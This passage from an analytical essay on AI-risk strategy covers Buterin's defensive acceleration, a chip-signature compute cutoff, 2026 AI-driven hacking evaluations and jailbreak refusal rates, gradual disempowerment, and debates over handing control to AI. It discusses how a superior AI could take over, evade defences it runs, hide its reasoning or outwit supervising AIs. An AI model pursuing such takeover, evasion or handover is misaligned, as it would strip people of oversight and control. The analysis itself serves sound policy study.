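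Tool AI might make a longer wait less dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, slows age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they face today in waiting ten. He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials. Still, the case for Aguirre's ban gets stronger as his tools achieve more in medicine.

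Surgery is also a poor comparison because patients decide for themselves, while superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had not chosen it. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want it sooner than the young and comfortable do. A healthy child has the most to lose from a launch that goes wrong and has no say in it. A dying person can fairly reply that a ban is also a decision others make for them.

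For many settings of his model, Bostrom would have developers move fast until they have AGI and then pause briefly before releasing it, because researchers learn most about safety from the real system. Aguirre calls building a system first and then deciding whether it is safe "a dangerous road", since its owners will be tempted to use it and others to steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to be near this point, with strong models they have not released. Such models are good for research, as Bostrom expects, but a pause after building works only if people can contain the system, and Amodei's swarm of agents did its damage before anyone had decided the system was ready.

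### Refusing with conditions

Aguirre wants a halt that its supporters could be persuaded to end. His agency could raise the cap, and he allows that people might one day let machines run the world, if they had good evidence that the machines would do it better and treat us well. The Statement on Superintelligence also names conditions for lifting its ban. In that sense, both proposals engage with advanced AI rather than merely resist it, because they set out in advance what it would take to accept it.

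The conditions for lifting the ban are still too vague. Some scientists will nearly always disagree, so opponents could use the requirement for "broad scientific consensus" to keep the ban forever, while a company in a hurry could claim that the consensus already exists. Pachocki's milestones are more useful because researchers could tell whether they had reached one, but he would leave it to developers to commit to them. A government could combine the two proposals by writing definite tests into law and giving the final decision to people who do not profit from the outcome.

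A halt would also have to fund the work needed to pass those tests. Bostrom's model gives little reason to wait when safety research is hardly progressing, and Amodei's question about what people would do with the extra time applies to any halt. Aguirre has a partial answer, since his plan lets researchers study models below the cap and look for mathematical proofs that a system will obey a shutdown. But he describes how to impose a halt in much more detail than how to find out whether it is safe to lift it. The best time for that research may be soon, because if models keep getting better at hiding their reasoning, people who halt later will have worse tools for deciding when to start again.

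## The proposal to build defensive technology first

Aguirre wants to stop AI from becoming too powerful to control. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, wants people to make the world harder to attack, which they could start doing before anyone agrees to a halt. He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it d/acc, usually expanded as defensive acceleration, though he also lets the "d" stand for other words, including decentralised and differential. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, provided these don't also hand power to a small group.

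Two days after the essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that it combines many ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology and very uneasy about slowing it down, but he thinks AI could kill everyone. He also fears the governments that might offer to protect us from it.

### The order in which technologies arrive

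Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. His view accepts part of technological determinism, since he thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought they might still affect how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He advised slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had such weapons.

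Suppose that someone will be able to make a new biological weapon in ten years, that a vaccine against it will take thirteen years, and that each year between the two carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk over the three-year gap is about 14 percent. If extra money brings the vaccine forward by two years, the risk falls to 5 percent, although both technologies are still developed.

Delaying the weapon by two years would reduce the risk by the same amount, so the size of the reduction is no reason to prefer acceleration. Buterin prefers it for practical reasons. Slowing technology down also delays its benefits, and in his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He thinks restraint can help, since nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but that it cannot last forever. Defence also doesn't require a rival's consent. For example, a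 city that installs air filters is safer even if no other city does.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin first separates the physical world from the world of information, and then splits each in two.

| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters and broken supply chains | Sturdier infrastructure, satellite internet, local self-sufficiency |
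| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, cheap tests, vaccines with open designs |
| Cyber | Hacking, theft and loss of privacy | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets |

The border between the last two depends on whether reasonable people can agree who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a bank account is in the wrong, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. Buterin therefore likes Community Notes, the system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it, so no central authority has to decide what is true. Its weakness is that an accurate correction may still fail to win approval from both sides.

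The biological case is the most persuasive. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when filters already clean most indoor air and pocket testers can detect the virus in a single breath. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease is gone within two months without anyone needing to order a lockdown. The numbers are plausible. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5, then the outbreak would shrink if 60 percent of people didn't pass the virus on, because each case would lead to only 0.6 new ones. Without the filters, the figure would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing.

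Buterin ties defence to freedom by arguing that when attack is easy, frightened people turn to a strong protector, who may then stay in charge for good. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Mountains have also protected Afghanistan from several empires without making it a liberal democracy, so easy defence seems to make free government possible rather than likely. Defensive technology can also serve the powerful, as medieval castles did by helping lords dominate the people outside them. Buterin contrasts d/acc with castles for that reason, and demands that a technology spread power as well as protect.

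Buterin thinks AI makes this demand more urgent. Past tyrants could not watch everyone, and they needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, some of whom refused. With AI to interpret surveillance and robots to fight, a few hundred people might control a country permanently. He ran nine small polls on social media asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. Delay won all nine, usually by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of humanity, but the result was the same whichever company, government or international body he named as the monopolist.

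### Speed without selection

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement Verdon founded, rejects this kind of selection. Its supporters argue that technology has lengthened lives and reduced poverty almost everywhere, while people who predicted disaster have mostly been wrong. They think nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will turn out well, so they would rather let markets try many at once and drop the failures. They expect officials who pick the safe ones to make mistakes, protect established companies and gain powers that are hard to take back. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that letting people die whom faster AI could have saved is a form of murder. Accelerationists also think that many competing AI systems would be safer than one under government control.

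Buterin agrees with much of e/acc. He thinks American drug regulators are far too willing to delay treatments, and he calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. But he doesn't believe that technological progress automatically fixes the problems it causes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of support from people worried about the climate. He is also wary of the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to rest on the assumption that the strongest country will always be on the right side.

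The accelerationists' point about ignorance is a weaker objection to d/acc than to a licensing system. Someone who funds the wrong air filter wastes money but doesn't stop anyone else from building a better one. The objection is stronger when Buterin moves from promoting some technologies to discouraging others, because discouraging the wrong one can deprive people of a cure.

### Liability and a weekly signature

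The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that fifty years would be enough to build all these defences, but superintelligence may be only about six years away, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin's 2025 follow-up proposes two fallback measures.

Buterin would try liability first. Aguirre would make the companies that build or run the AI pay for its harm, while Buterin would start with users because they decide what the AI does. Users who might have to pay would prefer tools that obey them to agents that act on their own. Since many users could not afford the damages, he would hold companies responsible too. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every data centre operator a strong reason to improve security, although it would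 be harsh on a small clinic that had done its best to protect its equipment. Liability works only if someone survives to sue, so it is of limited use against the worst outcomes.

If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. Buterin considers armies the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

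The scheme fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but one body could still threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions.

Such a cut would not work for long either. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up for a 90 percent cut in about 15 months and a 99 percent cut in about two and a half years. Progress would probably slow with fewer chips for experiments, so it might take longer. Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps and expects whatever runs on a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in five years, so the defences have to be ready by then.

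### Cybersecurity in 2026

Software security is the first serious test of the proposal against powerful AI. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an intruder do something the program's makers meant to forbid. Defenders and attackers search for these mistakes in the same way, and AI helps both. After finding one, defenders have to write a fix and persuade every user to install it, because an attacker needs only one user who hasn't.

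In autumn 2026, AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and the people who disclosed them hurried to get them fixed. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, reports that some call the episode "Black October". Ball, who now works at OpenAI, expects other AI capabilities to set off similar rushes to use them for good before malicious people use them for harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, describe growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" that could disable large parts of the internet.

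Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks, though Horne expected one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

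On November 24 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI was finding new flaws for defenders at record speed, but the attackers got in through old ones that nobody had closed. They often used software that security teams had written to test their own defences, and ran it with cheap open models.

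In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker doesn't care if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital has to check that a fix won't break the machines its patients depend on.

The attackers' tools are also improving quickly. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected one in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) says the institute had expected the test to hold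 "for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Even so, the models found routes into the network that nobody had planted. On a hopeful reading, a defender who ran the same model first could have found and closed those routes, which is why early access matters so much.

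### Who gains from early access

If an AI company lets defenders use a new model before everyone else, they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get a comparable model. This is differential technological development on a scale of weeks or months. The company itself has the model even before the defenders do. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) explains that the company's researchers used an unreleased model for several months to find critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. During that time, a private company knew ways into other people's computers that hardly anyone else did. Nothing suggests Anthropic misused this knowledge, but the public had to rely on its good behaviour.

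Large software makers benefit next, since they have the staff to act on a warning. Small organisations usually benefit only when a fix reaches them. If a million websites run a flawed program and 95 percent install the fix in time, 50,000 remain vulnerable. Publishing the fix can also help attackers find the flaw.

Early knowledge of a flaw is also hard to contain. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how researchers using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. They planned to release the fix before they announced the problem. One of them told Dan Lorenc, the head of a security company, that something was coming. His company found the flaw independently that night and later shipped repaired software before the agreed time. This protected its customers early but gave everyone else less warning than planned.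 A hint that a flaw exists may now be enough for anyone with a good model to find it.

Blocking public access to a model's dangerous uses after release is also difficult. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules), up from 59 percent for the previous model. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though a company that monitors its accounts may notice after the third or fourth try. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

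Early access requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. When the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it had no specific legal authority and no fixed threshold, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Governments also have intelligence agencies that would rather exploit some flaws than fix them. Early access therefore meets Buterin's demand for defence but not his demand that it be decentralised. It would help to publish rules, give places to the volunteers who maintain free software, and set a date by which everyone learns of a flaw, but early access will always give a few people a head start.

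### Telling defence from offence, and winning

Buterin admits that people can't classify every technology neatly as defensive or offensive, and compares the difficulty to disputes over what counts as freedom. The distinction is still worth keeping because some cases are clear. An air filter, for example, protects people and is nearly useless as a weapon. But AI that finds vulnerabilities, the technology that matters most right now, is hard to classify. Even a missile shield can serve an aggressor, since a country that expects to survive retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

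It may be more useful to ask what would happen if everyone had a technology, including the worst people. Attacks with germs would get harder if everyone had air filters. An AI that finds software flaws would make attacks easier at first, but might make them harder once defenders had fixed nearly every flaw it could find. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), arguing that growing investment can favour attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

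Fixing most of a program's flaws is not enough. If a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 90, and an attacker has a one in five chance of finding each of the remaining 10, the attacker will find at least one about 89 percent of the time. The defenders' odds improve if both sides use the same model, because attackers will tend to miss the same flaws that defenders missed. But each stronger model finds more flaws, so defenders would need a head start with every generation, at least until they replaced old software with programs that have far fewer flaws.

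Defence won't win everywhere, as nuclear weapons show. After eighty years, nobody has a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack, and countries rely on the threat of retaliation instead. Buterin's historical examples are also weak because smog and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage slowly, which gave people years to notice and respond. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might not leave time for a second attempt.

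### When the AI is the strongest actor

Buterin's follow-up matches defences to the ways an AI might take over the world. Cyber defence would counter hacking, biological defence would counter an engineered plague, and information defence would counter mass persuasion. These would make a takeover harder, and could well stop an AI that was only somewhat more capable than people. They would also help against ordinary criminals and viruses, so the money would not be wasted if the AI never turned hostile.

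Defensive technologies offer much less protection against an AI far more capable than humans. Such an AI could look for a method of attack that nobody had thought to defend against. People would probably have to use AI to run the defences, which would give that AI access to every network it guards. An AI might not need to attack at all if people had already let it do their work and make their decisions.

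One answer is to have many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that the balance would hold. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he explained that it depends on how AI grows. If two systems both double in power every year, a leader that starts 11 percent ahead stays 11 percent ahead. But if each system's growth rate rises in proportion to its power, as might happen if AI improves itself, the lead widens. The leader is about twice as powerful as its rival by the time it has grown tenfold, and twelve times as powerful by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Ethereum's experience is mildly encouraging, because its community cut the share of the network running the most popular program from over 70 percent to under 45, although this took deliberate effort by people who were still in charge.

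Buterin concedes in the 2023 essay that defensive technology does not settle what to do about superintelligence. In the long term, he proposes that people merge with AI through brain implants and perhaps uploading, so that they do not become its pets. This proposal has the problems already described for Musk's version, mainly that a faster connection does not make the human part think faster.

Defences are most likely to survive a much smarter opponent if they don't depend on outthinking it. A filter, for example, removes a germ no matter who designed the germ. Formal verification, which Buterin also recommends, uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. A simple program can check the proof, even if an untrusted AI wrote it. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.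 The proof took roughly twenty person-years. AI could reduce the labour enough to make such proofs practical for far more of the world's software. However, a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and it cannot stop a system's owner from giving an AI the password.

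## The proposal to adapt and evolve alongside AI

Buterin designed his defences against an AI that attacks. They would help much less if people gradually handed their work and decisions to AI because it was useful. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, expect something like this to happen and think it could go well. In late 2024, they wrote in an essay for TIME that humanity was on the cusp of "an epoch of coexistence and coevolution with AI". The essay draws on *Genesis* (2024), a book they wrote with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023.

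### What Schmidt and Mundie mean by coevolution

In biology, two species coevolve when each changes in response to the other. This can benefit both, as with flowers and bees, or harm one, as with parasites and their hosts. Schmidt and Mundie use the term loosely to describe people sharing their lives with machines. They imagine a child who grows up with an expert on every subject in their pocket, a farmer who asks a phone when to sow, and agents that anticipate people's choices and carry them out unprompted. They also imagine AI replacing soldiers as the main combatants in war. They expected artificial general intelligence within about four years and thought people would have to change along with it.

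They would train AI to have a special regard for humans, and they want society to value what gives human lives meaning, such as sport, the arts and the work of interpreting what AI discovers. They are wary of people re-engineering their biology to keep up, but they also fear that people would lose part of what makes them human if they left all exploration to AI. They conclude that if people can't or won't become more like AI, AI has to become more like people "while we are still able". That would almost certainly mean using AI to control AI, because they expect agents to coordinate in ways that humans cannot understand.

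The essay leaves open how people would know whether the supervising AI was doing its job. If people can't follow what the agents are doing, they can't easily check the supervisor's report that the agents are behaving well. They could deliberately make some agents misbehave and see whether the supervisor catches it, but this tests only for misbehaviour that people can think of. Schmidt and Mundie also want worldwide agreement on the values that AI should learn, but they don't say who would take part or what would happen if the talks failed.

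The essay says coexistence is more likely than extinction or loss of control "if and only if we act now". Taken literally, this means that acting now would be enough to make coexistence more likely, which is hard to assess because the essay is so vague about what action to take. Adapting together is also difficult because customs change over decades and human bodies over thousands of years, while AI companies release new models every few months. In nature, the side that changes faster often has the advantage, which is why people need a new flu vaccine every year. AI could adapt quickly to people, but only if people keep control of how it changes.

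### What 386 experts expect

According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, researchers at Elon University in North Carolina invited more than 4,000 people, from AI executives to philosophers, to say how humanity would cope with a larger role for AI. Between December 26, 2025 and February 12, 2026, 386 of them answered at least part of the survey, and 249 wrote at least a sentence or two of their own.

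Asked when AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems, 82 percent of respondents said within ten years and another 13 percent said in ten to twenty. Asked how much of people's activities and decisions AI would by then "influence, guide or control," 19 percent said nearly all and 37 percent said most, which together make the 56 percent in the center's summary. Respondents split almost evenly on whether people would like this. About 31 percent expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32 percent expected the reverse, and 33 percent expected equal amounts. About 45 percent thought most people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all.

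Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) summarises the main risk respondents described as people slowly losing control, rather than a sudden disaster. Many respondents doubted that individuals could deal with this alone. The Imagining the Digital Future Center calls their answer an "institutions-first" agenda. Governments would set enforceable limits on AI, require independent audits before release and give people a way to contest automated decisions. Companies would reserve some areas of work for humans. Designers would build in "friction", pauses that make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that individuals cannot realistically find the errors in complex systems, so they need courts and regulators that can act for them.

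A canvass like this, which the center itself calls non-scientific, is useful for collecting arguments and worries, but it can't show what share of experts hold a view. The center chose whom to invite, drawing about half from its earlier studies, and people who think AI matters were probably more likely to reply. Roughly 345 people answered each question, so the 82 percent amounts to about 283 people. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 7 percent, if all who didn't reply disagreed, to 98 percent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is realistic, but the responses don't show where between them the true share lies.

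The 56 percent is even harder to interpret because the question's wording does not distinguish influence from control. It covers both an AI weather forecast that influences what people wear and an AI judge that would control whether someone goes to prison.

### A chrysalis or a political decision

John Smart, a futurist who heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, was among the most hopeful respondents in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Ultimate Team-Up*. He says the transition to life with AI "is not a cage; it is a chrysalis." He sees AI as the newest in a long series of natural networks, after genes, nervous systems and culture, and argues that the older networks survive when a new one appears. He thinks people are domesticating AI much as they domesticated animals, by keeping the systems that serve them and retiring the others.

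Smart expects a balance between large AI systems, run by companies and governments, and personal AIs that individuals control. If a company abused its power, millions of personal AIs would organise a boycott or send regulators legal arguments. He cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and others as showing that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement of 3.5 percent of its population. He says people could reach that threshold without marching in the streets if personal AIs acted for them.

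But mass movements succeed largely because of who takes part. A government that faces one may lose workers, taxpayers and the loyalty of its soldiers. A million software agents would take none of these away, and officials would soon learn to ignore them because anyone could create a million more. The comparison with domestication has a similar weakness. People domesticated dogs because people controlled the dogs' food and breeding, and if AI systems came to control the equivalent for humans, humans would be the ones domesticated. Smart's practical advice is sounder. He suggests never letting a single AI make a critical decision, and asking AI for the strongest argument against one's own beliefs.

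Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, rejects the survey's premise that AI is a force from outside society to which people must adjust. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Additional Observations*, she calls AI "a thoroughly human project". She thinks the idea of resilience, familiar from climate change, reinforces the assumption that AI is inevitable or at least irreversible. In her view, whether people have to adapt depends on whether investment in AI continues on the present scale. She treats this as a political question and asks who benefits and who loses.

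Suchman is right about the survey. Respondents could say that AI would never play a larger role, as 1 percent did, but none of the published multiple-choice questions was about whether it should. Her doubt that far more advanced AI is a real prospect is less convincing, since AI has advanced a great deal in the ten months since the survey closed. Her main point still holds, because people have more reason to want a say over a powerful technology than over a weak one. Smart could reply that a vote in one country does not bind laboratories in another.

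### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most thorough argument against simply adapting. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence just because AI becomes a better choice than a person for one role after another. This would not require an AI attack, a sudden leap in ability, or anyone deciding to transfer authority to machines.

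They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

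Wages tie the economy to what people want, because people earn money by being useful and companies then produce what those people want to buy. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does the same work for less, competition will push companies to replace their staff, as the Mechanize founders also argue. Employers also don't have to give AI systems rest or a minimum wage. When people expect automation, they stop training for jobs they think AI will take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and another reason to automate.

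People might get richer while this happened. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 60 to 12 percent, workers' total income would double, but most businesses would have less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, AI businesses can use land and energy more profitably than people can, and so outbid them. Entertainment might then be almost free while food and housing became unaffordable.

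A state depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has less need to listen to its citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in the source of a state's revenue. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

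A government with AI police and soldiers would lose that need as well. Buterin warned that it would have nobody to refuse its orders. By contrast, East German security forces in Leipzig held back from firing on about 70,000 demonstrators in October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them, which would make the government harder to challenge even in court.

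Culture depends on people because ideas need human minds to spread. Harmful ideas have often done well, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas weakens once AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

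Each loss can make the others worse. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and a friendlier public, and then replace more workers. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence politics and culture in this way for decades. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it at a time when it needs them less and less. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

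*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this spiral because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on elections and trust. But those effects are still in dispute, and the argument doesn't require the spiral to begin in any particular place.

Making every AI system obedient would not stop the process. Each one might do what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want, much as every driver can take the quickest route and still end up in a traffic jam. Working alongside AI, as Schmidt, Mundie and Smart recommend, might start the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face autonomous AI. If such a team outcompetes other workers because it is faster, but its human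 members let the AI decide what is worth saying, then even work signed by a person can stop reflecting human values.

### Pensioners, strikes and backlash

Kulveit and colleagues may underrate deliberate control. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet most rich democracies treat them generously, in part because they vote. The researchers could reply that retired people have working children who would object if the state neglected them, and that elections are safe only while human officials and soldiers would refuse to cancel them. That is plausible, but the example still suggests that political rights could outlast economic usefulness for quite a while.

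Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic, because all the feedback in them makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, which could slow the process, reverse it or turn it in an unexpected direction. The expectation of advanced AI might cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

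A forecast that leaves out a backlash is certainly incomplete, but how much a backlash achieves depends on what people can withhold. Dockworkers can close a port by striking only while the port needs dockworkers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence because they are needed, opposition will work best early, before machines have replaced the people who would have to join it.

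### Jobs in 2026

If institutions are starting to need people less, employment data may show it early. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other occupations, after allowing for other changes at each employer. Employment of experienced workers had held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does tasks itself instead of helping people do them.

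The drop among young workers fits the part of the argument about training. A company that expects AI to do its junior work has less reason to hire beginners, and in ten years it will have fewer experienced people to choose from. But the study cannot show that employers are thinking this way, and other pressures on the same occupations may explain some of the gap.

AI's effect appears milder in layoff data. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis by the Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong, who found visible effects in a few industries such as marketing, customer service and technology. About 208,000 layoffs were attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or around 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom employers nationwide lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The figure could be too high, since companies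 may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, since layoff counts leave out people who would have been hired if not for AI.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI displaces workers overall. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review by an advocacy group, found that 13 of 28 widely cited studies report or predict significant displacement. It also warns that some of the most cited studies rely entirely on data from AI companies.

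Dean Ball is encouraged by how slowly AI has displaced people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture he gave in October. Ball said that if people who expect machines to sideline humans had learned five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

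Ball's observation is good evidence that a capable machine does not quickly take over a job, but weaker evidence about where the process ends. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise for a while as people concentrate on the remaining tasks, then collapse only shortly before automation is complete. A healthy job market is therefore consistent with both their view and Ball's.

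Other figures would test the argument better. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would also help. If both of these stayed steady for a decade while AI did far more of the work, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument.

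### Remedies and the power to refuse

Besides measurement, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They also propose faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because costlier rules are more tempting to evade, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan". In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with them about the danger and adds that "all known options seem horrible".

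*Position* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, urges governments to pass a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI systems process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The advice about timing is good, but a government funded mainly by a token tax would depend more on AI companies than on working people, which is the condition the paper warns about. Paying the revenue into a citizen-owned fund might help. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016, so even that arrangement needs voters who can defend it.

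These remedies have to preserve people's ability to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI is therefore not enough by itself. For example, a hospital that relies on AI for diagnosis can still switch it off if it has kept training its doctors to diagnose, but if it has stopped training them, the legal right to switch the AI off won't help.

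David Vivancos, another respondent to the survey, thinks it is already impossible to refuse AI, and that people who hesitate will lose their chance to shape how society accepts it. He is partly right about individuals. Chris Boese, a user-experience researcher who also responded, compared avoiding AI in 2026 to trying to live without touching plastic. Groups are in a different position, because a union or country that promised in advance to accept every new machine would have nothing to bargain with.

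Adapting without any power to refuse is closer to compliance than to engagement. The pastoral counsellor Angela Butts Chester similarly distinguished between coping with new conditions and being able to "evaluate, contest and reshape" them. A respondent quoted in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* warned of a resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender", though this does not describe people who choose to adapt and can still reverse that choice.

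Keeping a choice reversible costs money because it requires maintaining skills that seem redundant most of the time. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, since constant autopilot use could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Airlines have an obvious reason to pay for this practice, because a pilot's lost skill can cause a crash within minutes. A government that let its citizens' skills and bargaining power lapse might not discover the loss for decades.

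## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose their influence without deciding to give it up. In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI companies argued about whether humans should choose to give it up. A handover is a deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from humans to AI, in which humans survive. Its supporters, often called handoverists, think it may be the best outcome for people, whereas successionists would accept humanity's replacement.

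Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in a lecture at Harvard on October 22. The Harvard Crimson reported that Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, and in November he published an essay with that title.

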